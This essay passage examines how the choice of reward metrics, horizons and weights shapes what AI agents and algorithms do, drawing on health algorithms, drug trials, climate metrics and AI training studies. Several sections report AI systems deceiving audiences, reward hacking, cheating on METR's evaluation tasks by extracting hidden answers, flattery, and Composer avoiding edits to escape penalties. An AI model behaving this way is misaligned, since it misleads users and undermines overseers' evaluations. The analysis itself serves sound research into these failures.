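Users can also postpone choosing the weights without living through the consequences first. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with separate rewards, such as one for fitness and one for sleep. It looks for a set of good ways of acting that make different trade-offs, and a person picks one after comparing their expected results.

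The method discards any option that another option beats, meaning that the other is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The options that remain form what economists call the Pareto front. In the first year, the two exercise programmes discussed earlier change the user's fitness and sleep by (6, −4) and (2, 1). Add a third programme, C, with a result of (3, −2):

| Programme | Fitness | Sleep | Total with weight w on sleep |
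|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −4 | 6 − 4w |
| B | +2 | +1 | 2 + w |
| C | +3 | −2 | 3 − 2w |

A improves fitness the most but also reduces sleep the most, B does the least of both, and C falls between them. None of the three is better than another on both counts, so all three belong on the front, and a user could reasonably want any of them.

Yet no weighted sum selects C. Its total is higher than A's only if w is above 1.5, and higher than B's only if w is below one third. No weight meets both conditions, and if fitness counts for nothing, B wins on sleep. C always loses because it is worse than a mixture of the other two. Someone who followed A for a quarter of the time and B for the rest would average 3 points of fitness, the same as with C, and lose only 0.25 of a point of sleep on average.

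Such a mixture may not be available, because a user who has to commit to one programme can't have a quarter of A. She could toss two coins and choose A if both came up heads, but she would have a one-in-four chance of losing 4 points of sleep. If she wants as much fitness as possible without losing more than 2 points of sleep, C is the right programme for her. A rule with such a limit selects C, but a designer who generates the menu by trying different weights will never show it to her.

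Multi-objective learning therefore lets the user postpone deciding how much sleep is worth how much fitness until she can see the expected results. Deciding then is easier than choosing an abstract weight and safer than trying each programme in turn. If she later changes her mind, she can choose again from the same options without retraining the agent, provided that the forecasts still hold.

Somebody still has to choose which quantities to list, how to measure them and whether more of each is better. The partner's fitness isn't in the table, so the user can't take it into account when she reads the table. The period also affects which options she sees. If fitness includes the second year at full weight, and B adds 8 points that year while A adds none, B's result becomes (10, 1). B then beats A on both counts, so A is dropped from the menu before she can consider it.

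Menus can also become too long to read. With ten quantities and only three possible weights for each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, weightings to try. Many will lead to the same option, but the user may still face hundreds of options, and whoever shortens the list will exclude some trade-offs she might have chosen. Somebody also has to decide who picks from the list. If the user wants A and the partner wants B, the menu can show what they would give up under each programme, but they will still have to settle the choice between themselves.

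## Does the quantity chosen change what the system does?

The figures for the two exercise programmes are invented, picked so that which programme is better depends on the metric. Real metrics might not differ in this way. If the metrics that sensible people propose nearly always lead to the same actions, choosing between them is still a value judgement, but it rarely changes what the system does.

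### Why reasonable metrics might agree

Good outcomes often occur together. Someone who gets fitter may also sleep better and feel less anxious, so an agent rewarded for improving any one of these might give much the same advice.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Imagine that two metrics, x and y, score several hundred exercise programmes, with both scores scaled so that the average programme gets 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, a programme that scores x on one metric will on average score

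E[y | x] = ρx

on the other. With ρ at 0.9, an agent that picks a programme scoring 2.5 on x can expect it to score 2.25 on y. Had it chosen by y directly, it could have got about 2.5, so using the "wrong" metric gives up only a tenth of the benefit.

This reasoning has two weak points. An average over everyone doesn't show who loses the missing tenth, and the correlation may not hold once an agent starts looking for ways to raise x.

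Designers can also prejudge wrongly in two ways. They can be wrong about ends, as when a hospital rewards an agent for saving money although it ought to care about its patients' health. Or they can value the right thing but be wrong about whether a proxy tracks it, as when the hospital rewards a slower pulse in the mistaken belief that this will make patients live longer. The second mistake is one of fact, so a study can expose it.

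### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used commercial algorithm. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but no information about race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

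The researchers compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' costs and illnesses. The scores predicted cost similarly for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

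The gap arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs each year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lack of trust in the health system and the way some doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

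The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same records, changing only the quantity to predict. The table describes the patients that each one placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Quantity predicted | Share who were Black | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
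| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The argument from correlation holds fairly well here on average. The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, and each algorithm was reasonably good at finding patients who scored highly on the other two quantities. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row. White patients outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one, so the overall correlation could stay high even if many Black patients lost their places.

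Whether the designers valued the wrong thing or trusted a bad proxy depends on what they wanted. The algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and the data show that cost was a poor proxy for need. But Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme existed partly to reduce costs. A manager who cared mainly about the budget could agree with every figure in the table and still choose the top row, because the figures show which patients each algorithm favours but not which patients ought to come first.

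Doctors who looked at individual cases corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This required no new statistical technique. The article ends with a plan to put a better measure into a future version of the product.

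### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

The hospital algorithm only predicted costs and could not raise them. A badly chosen quantity could do more damage if it were the reward for an agent that can change it.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, an audience chose the one it preferred, and training made the model more likely to write that way. In one variant, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

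The audience was simulated. It consisted of twenty characters, all played by another language model, GPT-4o mini. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged which messages misrepresented the product or spread disinformation. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
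| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80 when the news story reported at least 78. But on the same task, Llama became more popular and less deceptive.

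The headline figures make the pattern look neater than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Some of the increases are also tiny. The 14.0 per cent increase is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of sales pitches, or about three more in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate.

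The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still increased, but the average change in election disinformation was zero.

El and Zou tested one of the gains on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This suggests that the sales training would work on real customers, but the test ended when the customer made a choice. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer who received a plastic case might return it and buy from someone else next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented claims in ways that their simulated audience couldn't.

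A seller that wants only sales might not consider any of this a failure. The reward did not measure honesty, and customers who believe a false claim suffer most of the harm. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a milder version of the same problem.

### Changing one term in the reward

El and Zou compared models before and after training, so they can't separate the effect of rewarding popularity from the effect of training in general. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer by training the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards that differed in a single term. The basic reward J was a score from a language model that judged each answer against a list of criteria. The altered reward was

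J + 0.5b

where b was 1 if the answer had some feature unrelated to its quality, such as praise for itself, and 0 if it didn't.

The researchers tried four features on two kinds of task. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers levelled off or fell. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the basic reward. With the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than before training.

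In the other two combinations, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance, and so had few opportunities to learn about the reward. A difference between two metrics therefore changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent discovers it.

The model began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, depending on the combination. A designer who compared the two rewards after 50 steps might have concluded that the extra term was harmless.

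Both the rewards in this experiment and the scores on the health test came from a model's reading of a text, not from measured consequences. The experiment shows how much one extra term can matter in training, but it doesn't compare two grounded rewards.

### Drugs that improved the measurement

Medicine offers better evidence on what happens when people trust a proxy, because trials can record both the proxy and deaths. Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppressed these beats would also prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with at least six extra beats an hour.

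Before the main comparison, doctors tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed then received either a drug or a placebo, so the drugs were known to improve the proxy in everyone the trial compared. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). Irregular rhythms killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors wanted them to prevent.

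An agent rewarded for reducing extra heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs, and more heartbeat recordings would only have reinforced that choice. The people involved didn't need to change their values to see the mistake, because they all wanted the patients to live and were wrong about what would achieve it.

The SIGNIFY trial is closer to Silver and Sutton's proposal because it concerns resting heart rate, one of the signals they suggest for a health agent. The drug ivabradine slows the heart without affecting blood pressure or how strongly the heart contracts. The trial compared it with a placebo in 19,102 people who had stable coronary artery disease, no clinical heart failure and a heart rate of at least 70 beats a minute. After three months, the average rate was 60.7 with the drug and 70.6 with the placebo, according to *The Role of Ivabradine in the Management of Angina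 Pectoris*. That difference of about ten beats is larger than the benefit of either running or climbing stairs in the invented example earlier, and the patients only had to take a pill twice a day.

The drug did not protect the patients who took it. The trial's main measure was death from heart disease or a non-fatal heart attack. The hazard ratio, which compares how often these events happened in the two groups, was 1.08 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.20), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4 per cent reduction to a 20 per cent increase. Among the 12,049 patients whose chest pain limited their activity, 7.6 per cent of those on the drug had one of these events, compared with 6.5 per cent of those on the placebo.

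That apparent harm may have been due to chance. *A genetic model of ivabradine recapitulates results from randomized clinical trials* studied people with a genetic variant that slows the heart, and found neither benefit nor harm on the same measure. In *Heart rate modulation in stable coronary artery disease without clinical heart failure*, Perna, Vagnarelli and colleagues (2016) consider the worse outcome in patients with chest pain surprising and its explanation uncertain.

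The trial's investigators concluded, as reported in The Hospitalist's *Ivabradine risky in severe angina*, that a fast heart rate in these patients is a marker of risk and not something doctors can change to improve the outcome. A toy model shows how a marker can mislead an agent. Let f be the number of beats a minute that a person's fitness takes off their pulse, and d the number that a drug takes off:

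pulse = 80 − f − d

health = f

If nobody takes the drug, a slower pulse correlates perfectly with better health, so a designer with years of records would have good reason to reward it. But the agent gets the same reward whether the pulse drops ten beats from the drug or from fitness, and most people find taking a pill easier than training for months. Once the agent recommends the drug, pulse falls and health doesn't change. The correlation ρ from the earlier argument described the world before the agent began to act on it.

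Adding more signals wouldn't necessarily help. If the reward also counted sleep and activity, a pill that slowed the heart and didn't affect the other two would still raise the total. User feedback could even make matters worse. Patients on ivabradine had less chest pain, so many would probably have told a health agent they were satisfied. They couldn't have felt their risk of a heart attack rise from 6.5 to 7.6 per cent.

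The same proxy can work for one group of patients and fail for another. In the earlier SHIFT trial, ivabradine reduced heart-related deaths and hospital stays among people with one type of heart failure. A health agent would therefore need to know which patients benefit from a slower pulse. A proxy's failure can also make people too cautious. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

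Both trials support Silver and Sutton's case against relying on expert forecasts, because only measured consequences showed that the doctors were wrong. But those consequences were deaths and heart attacks among thousands of patients, and the quick signals a wearable device can record would have made the drugs look beneficial.

### More searches and more revenue at Bing

Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a similar failure in an experiment on Bing, the company's search engine. Users who got worse search results made more searches and brought in more revenue.

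Someone who doesn't find the answer has to search again, and may click on an advertisement because the ordinary results are no use. The total number of searches is the number of visits multiplied by the searches per visit. In an invented example, a user who visits 20 times a month and searches twice each time makes 40 searches. If the results get worse, she might visit only 18 times but search three times on each visit, which makes 54. An agent rewarded for total searches would be rewarded for this 35 per cent increase, even though the user had started to visit less often.

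A designer who rewarded searches, believing they showed satisfaction, would have trusted a bad proxy. Revenue is less clear, because a company might want this month's revenue for its own sake, in which case worse results would serve its goal. If it cares about revenue over ten years, this month's figure is only a proxy, and possibly a bad one.

### One set of answers, three scores

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into a related problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates the experts' times, then fits a curve to the model's results.

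GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts and published the result of each choice (METR, 2026).

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
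| As success | More than 270 hours | |
| Leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, and the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

METR was evaluating the model, not training it, so the choice of rule changed METR's estimate but not what the model did. In training, the choice could affect behavior too. If cheating counted as success, a model would learn to cheat whenever that was easier than solving the task. If cheating counted as failure, the model would learn either to solve the task or to cheat in ways the scorers didn't notice. If the developers discarded attempts that involved cheating, the model would learn nothing from them.

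### How often the choice matters

People know about these cases because something surprising happened. Obermeyer and colleagues' article would have attracted far less attention if ranking patients by cost and by illness had identified the same people. Nobody has counted the metrics that worked well enough to go unreported.

We can therefore learn very little about the failure rate from published failures. If companies adopted 10,000 metrics and researchers wrote up ten that went badly wrong, those ten articles could have appeared whether 20 of the metrics had failed or 5,000. Wang and colleagues' six combinations out of eight don't provide a rate either, because the researchers designed the bonuses as shortcuts for the model to find.

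The cases also differ in how closely they resemble an agent learning from grounded rewards. The hospital algorithm made predictions, the heart trials involved no AI system, and the only agents trained on rewards were small language models with simulated audiences or judges. The cases are enough to refute the claim that reasonable metrics always lead to the same behavior. To measure how often such metrics lead to different behavior, a designer would have to collect a sample of proposed metrics before anyone knew their results, and train the same agent on each.

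Such a study would probably find that changing some parts of a metric alters what the system does more often than changing others. Replacing cost with illness changed which patients received help, but small changes to the weights on a fixed list of quantities may often change very little.

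## Can facts settle the period, the population and the weights?

When two metrics would make a system behave differently, somebody has to choose between them, and research might settle the choice. Scientists can measure how long methane stays in the air and how badly an illness limits people. Perhaps they could also find out which period a metric should cover, whose outcomes it should include and how much weight each quantity deserves.

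### Methane over 20 years and over 100

Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent meant to reduce global warming might use observed carbon dioxide levels as its reward. Other gases also warm the planet, and leaving them out could seriously mislead the agent. Suppose it manages an oil field where methane comes up with the oil. It can burn the methane in a flare, which turns each tonne into 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or release it unburnt. Released methane also turns into carbon dioxide, but only over years, so an agent rewarded for low readings in the near term would release it. Yet over 100 years, releasing the methane is about 11 times worse than burning it, according to a calculation on RealClimate (2021), a website run by climate scientists.

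To count both gases, a designer needs an exchange rate between them. Governments mostly use global warming potential (GWP), which compares the effects of releasing one kilogram of each gas. The effect in question is radiative forcing, the amount by which a gas upsets the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy it gives off to space. Let M(t) be the forcing from a kilogram of methane t years after its release, and C(t) the forcing from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Over a horizon of H years,

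GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ M(t) dt / ∫₀ᴴ C(t) dt

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the United Nations. Its 2021 report chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* puts methane's lifetime at 11.8 years. If M(t) shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/11.8), methane has exerted 82 per cent of its total forcing after 20 years and nearly all of it after 100. Much of the carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century, so the bottom of the fraction keeps growing after the top has almost stopped. A longer horizon therefore makes methane look less important.

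The IPCC's 2021 report gives methane a 100-year value of 29.8 if it leaks from fossil fuels and 27.0 if it comes from sources such as cattle, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?*. The choice of period affects the value much more than the source does. Fuglestvedt (2014), presenting the IPCC's previous report, gave methane a value of 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years.

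Suppose an agent can spend its budget on cutting either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With a 100-year horizon, the methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the agent cuts carbon dioxide. With a 20-year horizon, it counts as 84 tonnes, so the agent cuts methane.

Even perfect knowledge of how methane behaves would leave the agent with two different exchange rates, one for 20 years and one for 100. Fuglestvedt put the uncertainty at about 30 per cent either way for the 20-year value and 40 per cent for the 100-year value, which gives ranges of roughly 59 to 109 and 17 to 39, and these don't overlap. The difference is larger if the designer counts the rise in temperature in one future year instead of adding up the forcing. By that measure, a tonne of methane is worth 67 tonnes of carbon dioxide after 20 years and 4 after 100.

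No finding established 100 years as the right period. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC listed 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and warned readers not to attach any special significance to them. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, then used 100 years. Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha (2023) recount this history in *Overview* and reproduce advice to the UN's climate negotiators that the choice of a horizon "involves value judgments". Similarly, an IPCC presentation on economics gives some guidance on which discount rate is appropriate, then adds that "ultimately, however, these are normative choices."

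### What physics can settle once there is a goal

Facts become much more useful when people say what they want from the climate. In an example from another IPCC presentation, one country permanently cuts its methane emissions by 50 million tonnes a year. A second country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 27 times as many tonnes a year, which the 100-year GWP treats as equivalent. After a century, the two cuts have had similar effects on temperature, but the carbon dioxide cut has done less to lower the peak in warming before then.

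Physics shows that the 100-year GWP is a poor exchange rate between greenhouse gases if the goal is to limit peak warming, though it works well if the goal is a cooler planet in a hundred years. A designer who has chosen one of these goals can therefore be wrong about which metric serves it, and a climate scientist can correct the mistake.

Sometimes the choice of period doesn't change the decision. RealClimate points out that cutting methane has an outsized effect on the climate however one makes the comparison. In the case of the flares, the older values make releasing the methane about 10 times worse than burning it when measured over 100 years and 31 times worse over 20, so people who disagree about the period can still agree to keep the flares lit.

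Some researchers have tried to improve the exchange rate itself. Lynch, Cain and colleagues argue that a single factor can mislead, because methane disappears so quickly that its effect depends mainly on whether emissions are rising or falling. They support a method called GWP*, which counts new emissions heavily and continuing ones lightly. In the version in the IPCC presentation, a new source that emits one tonne of methane a year counts as 108 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for the first 20 years, and as 6.75 tonnes a year after that. Over a century this adds up to 2,700 tonnes, the same total as counting 27 tonnes every year, but the yearly counts follow the temperature more closely.

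The more accurate method, GWP*, raises a question about population. Suppose two countries have cattle herds of the same size, but one has kept its herd for generations and the other has only just built one up. An agent using GWP* would count the new herd's yearly emissions as 16 times the old herd's, even though both emit the same amount of methane. This is physically sound, because the new herd adds to the methane in the air while the old herd only keeps the level from falling. But physics cannot settle whether the first country should benefit from having started earlier.

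A government can look at several periods instead of committing itself to one. In *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential*, the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, recommends always giving the 20-year and 100-year values together. But an agent that maximises a single number still needs a metric that assigns a weight to each value.

### When an experiment can choose the period

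A company that wants to maximise its revenue over several years has already chosen its goal, so it can test by experiment how well this month's revenue predicts long-term revenue. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang ran such experiments on Google's search advertisements. A search engine can earn more immediately by showing more advertisements. But if many of them are poor, users may learn to ignore advertisements altogether, and each one will then earn less.

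An ordinary short test misses this loss, because users need time to change their habits. The researchers exposed randomly chosen groups of users to different advertising for a long period, then showed every group the same advertisements. Any difference in how often the groups then clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. Users learned to ignore advertisements, and Google used the findings to show fewer of them to people searching on phones.

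Suppose, for example, that extra advertisements raise revenue by an average of 6 per cent for six months, then lower it by 3 per cent in every later month because users have stopped looking. The company gains 36 per cent of a month's revenue in the first six months, and the later losses cancel that gain 18 months after the start. A company that plans further ahead than that should show fewer advertisements.

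The experiment shows that the break-even point is eighteen months, but not whether the company should care about what happens after that. A firm that will run out of cash by Christmas might sensibly accept every figure and still show more advertisements. The experiment measures users' irritation only through the clicks the company loses, so if people hate the advertisements but go on clicking, it records no harm.

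So the Google study settles a question about a proxy, because the goal was already fixed. In public health, researchers have disagreed about the goal itself.

### Counting years of healthy life

The Global Burden of Disease study is a long-running project that compares how much health people lose to different diseases and injuries. Its main unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. In its plain form,

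DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

The years of life lost are a reference lifespan minus the person's age at death. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as being dead. Researchers estimate it by asking people to compare states of health. If the reference lifespan is 85, someone who lives for 10 years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and dies at 75 has lost 2 years to the condition and 10 to early death, or 12 DALYs.

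In this count, the original study gave more weight to years in young and middle adulthood than to years in childhood or old age, and it discounted future years. Researchers dropped both adjustments in the 2010 revision.

Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. A vaccine would allow one child who would otherwise die at 5 to live to 85. A treatment would free 50 people, all aged 30, from ten years of a painful condition with a disability weight of 0.1. The vaccine averts 80 DALYs, and the treatment averts 50 (50 people × 10 years × 0.1).

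Now discount the future at a rate r. A run of L years that begins today counts as

(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the child's 80 years shrink to 30.3, while each patient's ten years shrink only to 8.6. The age weights here count each year between 20 and 60 as 1.2 years and every other year as 0.8. They are much simpler than the original study's weights but push in the same direction.

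| Rule | Vaccine | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 80 | 50 |
| Age weights only | 80 | 60 |
| Discounting only | 30.3 | 43.2 |
| Age weights and discounting | 30.2 | 51.8 |

The ministry would choose the vaccine under the plain count and the treatment under the full set of adjustments. Discounting accounts for most of the change, and the two programmes tie at a discount rate of about 1.5 per cent a year. The numbers of deaths and patients and the length of the patients' illness are the same in every row.

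Supporters of age weights point out that young adults often look after children and elderly parents, so their illnesses also harm the people who depend on them. Opponents reply that a healthy year is worth as much to a child or a pensioner as to anyone else. They add that if harm to dependants matters, researchers could count it directly instead of using age to guess who has dependants.

One argument for discounting future health is that we already discount future money. Suppose a fund could save 100 healthy years today, or earn 3 per cent interest and save 103 next year. A planner who doesn't discount health, and who expects the cost of treatment to stay the same, would always wait another year and never treat anyone. Opponents answer that this problem concerns when to spend money and doesn't make a future person's life less valuable. At 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts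 for about 5 per cent of a year today, which is a large reduction to base on a person's date of birth.

Facts bear on several of these points. Researchers can measure how many 35-year-olds support relatives and whether treatment costs are rising, and they can estimate how likely a benefit planned for 2060 is to arrive. They can also ask the public how it would weigh a child's year against an adult's. If most people gave the adult's year more weight, a ministry might have good democratic reasons to follow them, but the survey result alone would not be enough, since a majority can favour an unfair rule.

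Removing the adjustments still left a judgement in place, because a plain count uses an age weight of 1 at every age and a discount rate of zero. Many people find these settings easier to defend, and I think they are right about age, but no study of disease could have established them.

Someone also has to choose the reference lifespan, which is a decision about the population. If the ministry measured each death against local life expectancy, the death of a five-year-old would count as 80 lost years in a rich country where people live to 85, but 55 in a poorer one where they live to 60. An agent with a worldwide budget would have a reason to favour children in the richer country. The study avoids this by using the same reference for every country.

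### The price of a rejected suggestion

Designers of AI products also set weights of this kind, sometimes in a single line of a reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next and shows this as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these reactions. Cursor releases a new version, collects data on which suggestions people accept, updates the model and repeats. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

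The reward is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, because it depends on what the programmer does after seeing the suggestion. But the model also has to decide when to stay silent, since unwanted suggestions are distracting. Let a be the reward for an accepted suggestion and −b the reward for a rejected one, with 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

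pa − (1 − p)b

This is above zero when

p > b/(a + b)

Jain's example sets a at 0.75 and b at 0.25, so the model should show a suggestion whenever p is above 0.25. Rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same threshold, because it depends only on their ratio. The formula for the Spanish exam's pass mark has the same form.

Jain starts by supposing that the company wants suggestions with at least a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, then works out rewards that will produce this threshold. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, reportedly hid suggestions that scored below 15 per cent on what Jain guesses was a similar estimate. One accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones at a threshold of 25 per cent, and for between five and six at 15 per cent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

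Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which is ample data for estimating p but can't by itself determine the right ratio of a to b. Cursor could get closer by measuring the time that suggestions save or waste. If an accepted suggestion saves six seconds and a rejected one wastes two, a company that wants to save programmers' time should set the threshold at 2/(6 + 2), or 25 per cent. For longer suggestions that save 18 seconds when accepted and still waste two when rejected, it should be 10 per cent.

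That calculation settles the ratio for anyone who cares only about time. A programmer who loses her train of thought at every interruption may want a higher threshold, and a student who is learning to code may be better off without the suggestions he would most readily accept. The period over which a suggestion is judged also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If she accepts one and deletes it an hour later because it contained a bug, it still counts as a success.

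Even the published results look different under different metrics. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers used to accept 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. A designer who counts accepted suggestions would see almost no progress, while Jain's illustrative reward would roughly double, from 5 to 10.6.

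Experience can show that a weight is wrong in a way nobody expected. In March 2026, Cursor reported that Composer, another of its models, had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The reward could penalise bad code but not code that Composer never wrote. Staff saw from monitoring that the model was editing less and less, but they had to judge for themselves that the rate had fallen too far. They then changed the reward.

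### When the weights hardly matter

In all of these examples, the options trade one good thing against another. Weights can matter little when the task is instead to predict an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from several measurements. Statisticians usually fit the weights in a prediction formula to past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that a formula with equal weights often predicts about as well, provided that the measurements are on comparable scales and each one counts in the right direction.

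A short calculation shows why. Take two measurements, x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. One designer scores options by x + y and another by x + wy. The correlation between their scores is

(1 + w)√(1 + ρ) / √(2(1 + w² + 2ρw))

Suppose that the second designer thinks y is three times as important as x, so w is 3.

| Correlation between x and y | Correlation between the two designers' scores |
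|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

When x and y rise and fall together, the designers rank the options almost identically even though they disagree. Their rankings differ when a gain in x usually comes with a loss in y. Getting the direction of the weight wrong is worse than getting its size wrong, because the correlation between the scores is zero when w is −1.

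An agent's hardest choices tend to fall in the bottom rows, because the options on a Pareto front involve trade-offs. Across the three exercise programmes discussed earlier, the correlation between fitness and sleep is −0.92, so choosing equal weights would be a substantive decision about how much sleep to give up for fitness.

Putting measurements on comparable scales can also introduce an unnoticed choice of population. The usual method divides each measurement by its standard deviation. If resting pulse has a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute among all adults and 5 among athletes, a drop of one beat per minute counts twice as much when the designer uses the athletes' figure.

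Dawes could check his formulas against the grades that students later received, but a reward designer who weighs sleep against fitness has no record of the true value of each outcome to check against. People's later satisfaction can't serve as that record, because satisfaction is also a metric that somebody has to choose.

### Fifteen weightings of one reward

Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, tested different reward weights on AI agents. The agents did data science tasks, such as predicting which customers would leave a bank. Before penalties, the standard reward was

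0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality

where performance measures how accurate the agent's predictions are. The researchers compared this with 14 other weightings, using one language model, five tasks and 120 runs for each weighting. They judged every run by the accuracy of its final predictions on hidden data, on a scale where 0 matches a simple baseline and 1 matches a stronger reference model. Runs that produced no valid result scored 0.

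| Weights on performance, planning and code | Average final quality | 95% interval for the difference from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 (standard) | 0.521 | |
| Equal | 0.525 | −0.046 to 0.055 |
| Performance only | 0.531 | −0.041 to 0.062 |
| Planning only | 0.497 | −0.076 to 0.028 |
| Code only | 0.521 | −0.056 to 0.058 |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.550 | −0.017 to 0.075 |

The averages for all the alternatives lay between 0.496 and 0.550, and every interval included zero. The researchers also reported results separately for two ways of organising the agents' work. When the agents followed a fixed schedule, two weightings did better than the standard by margins whose intervals just excluded zero. But with 42 comparisons, about two such results would be unsurprising even if the weights made no difference.

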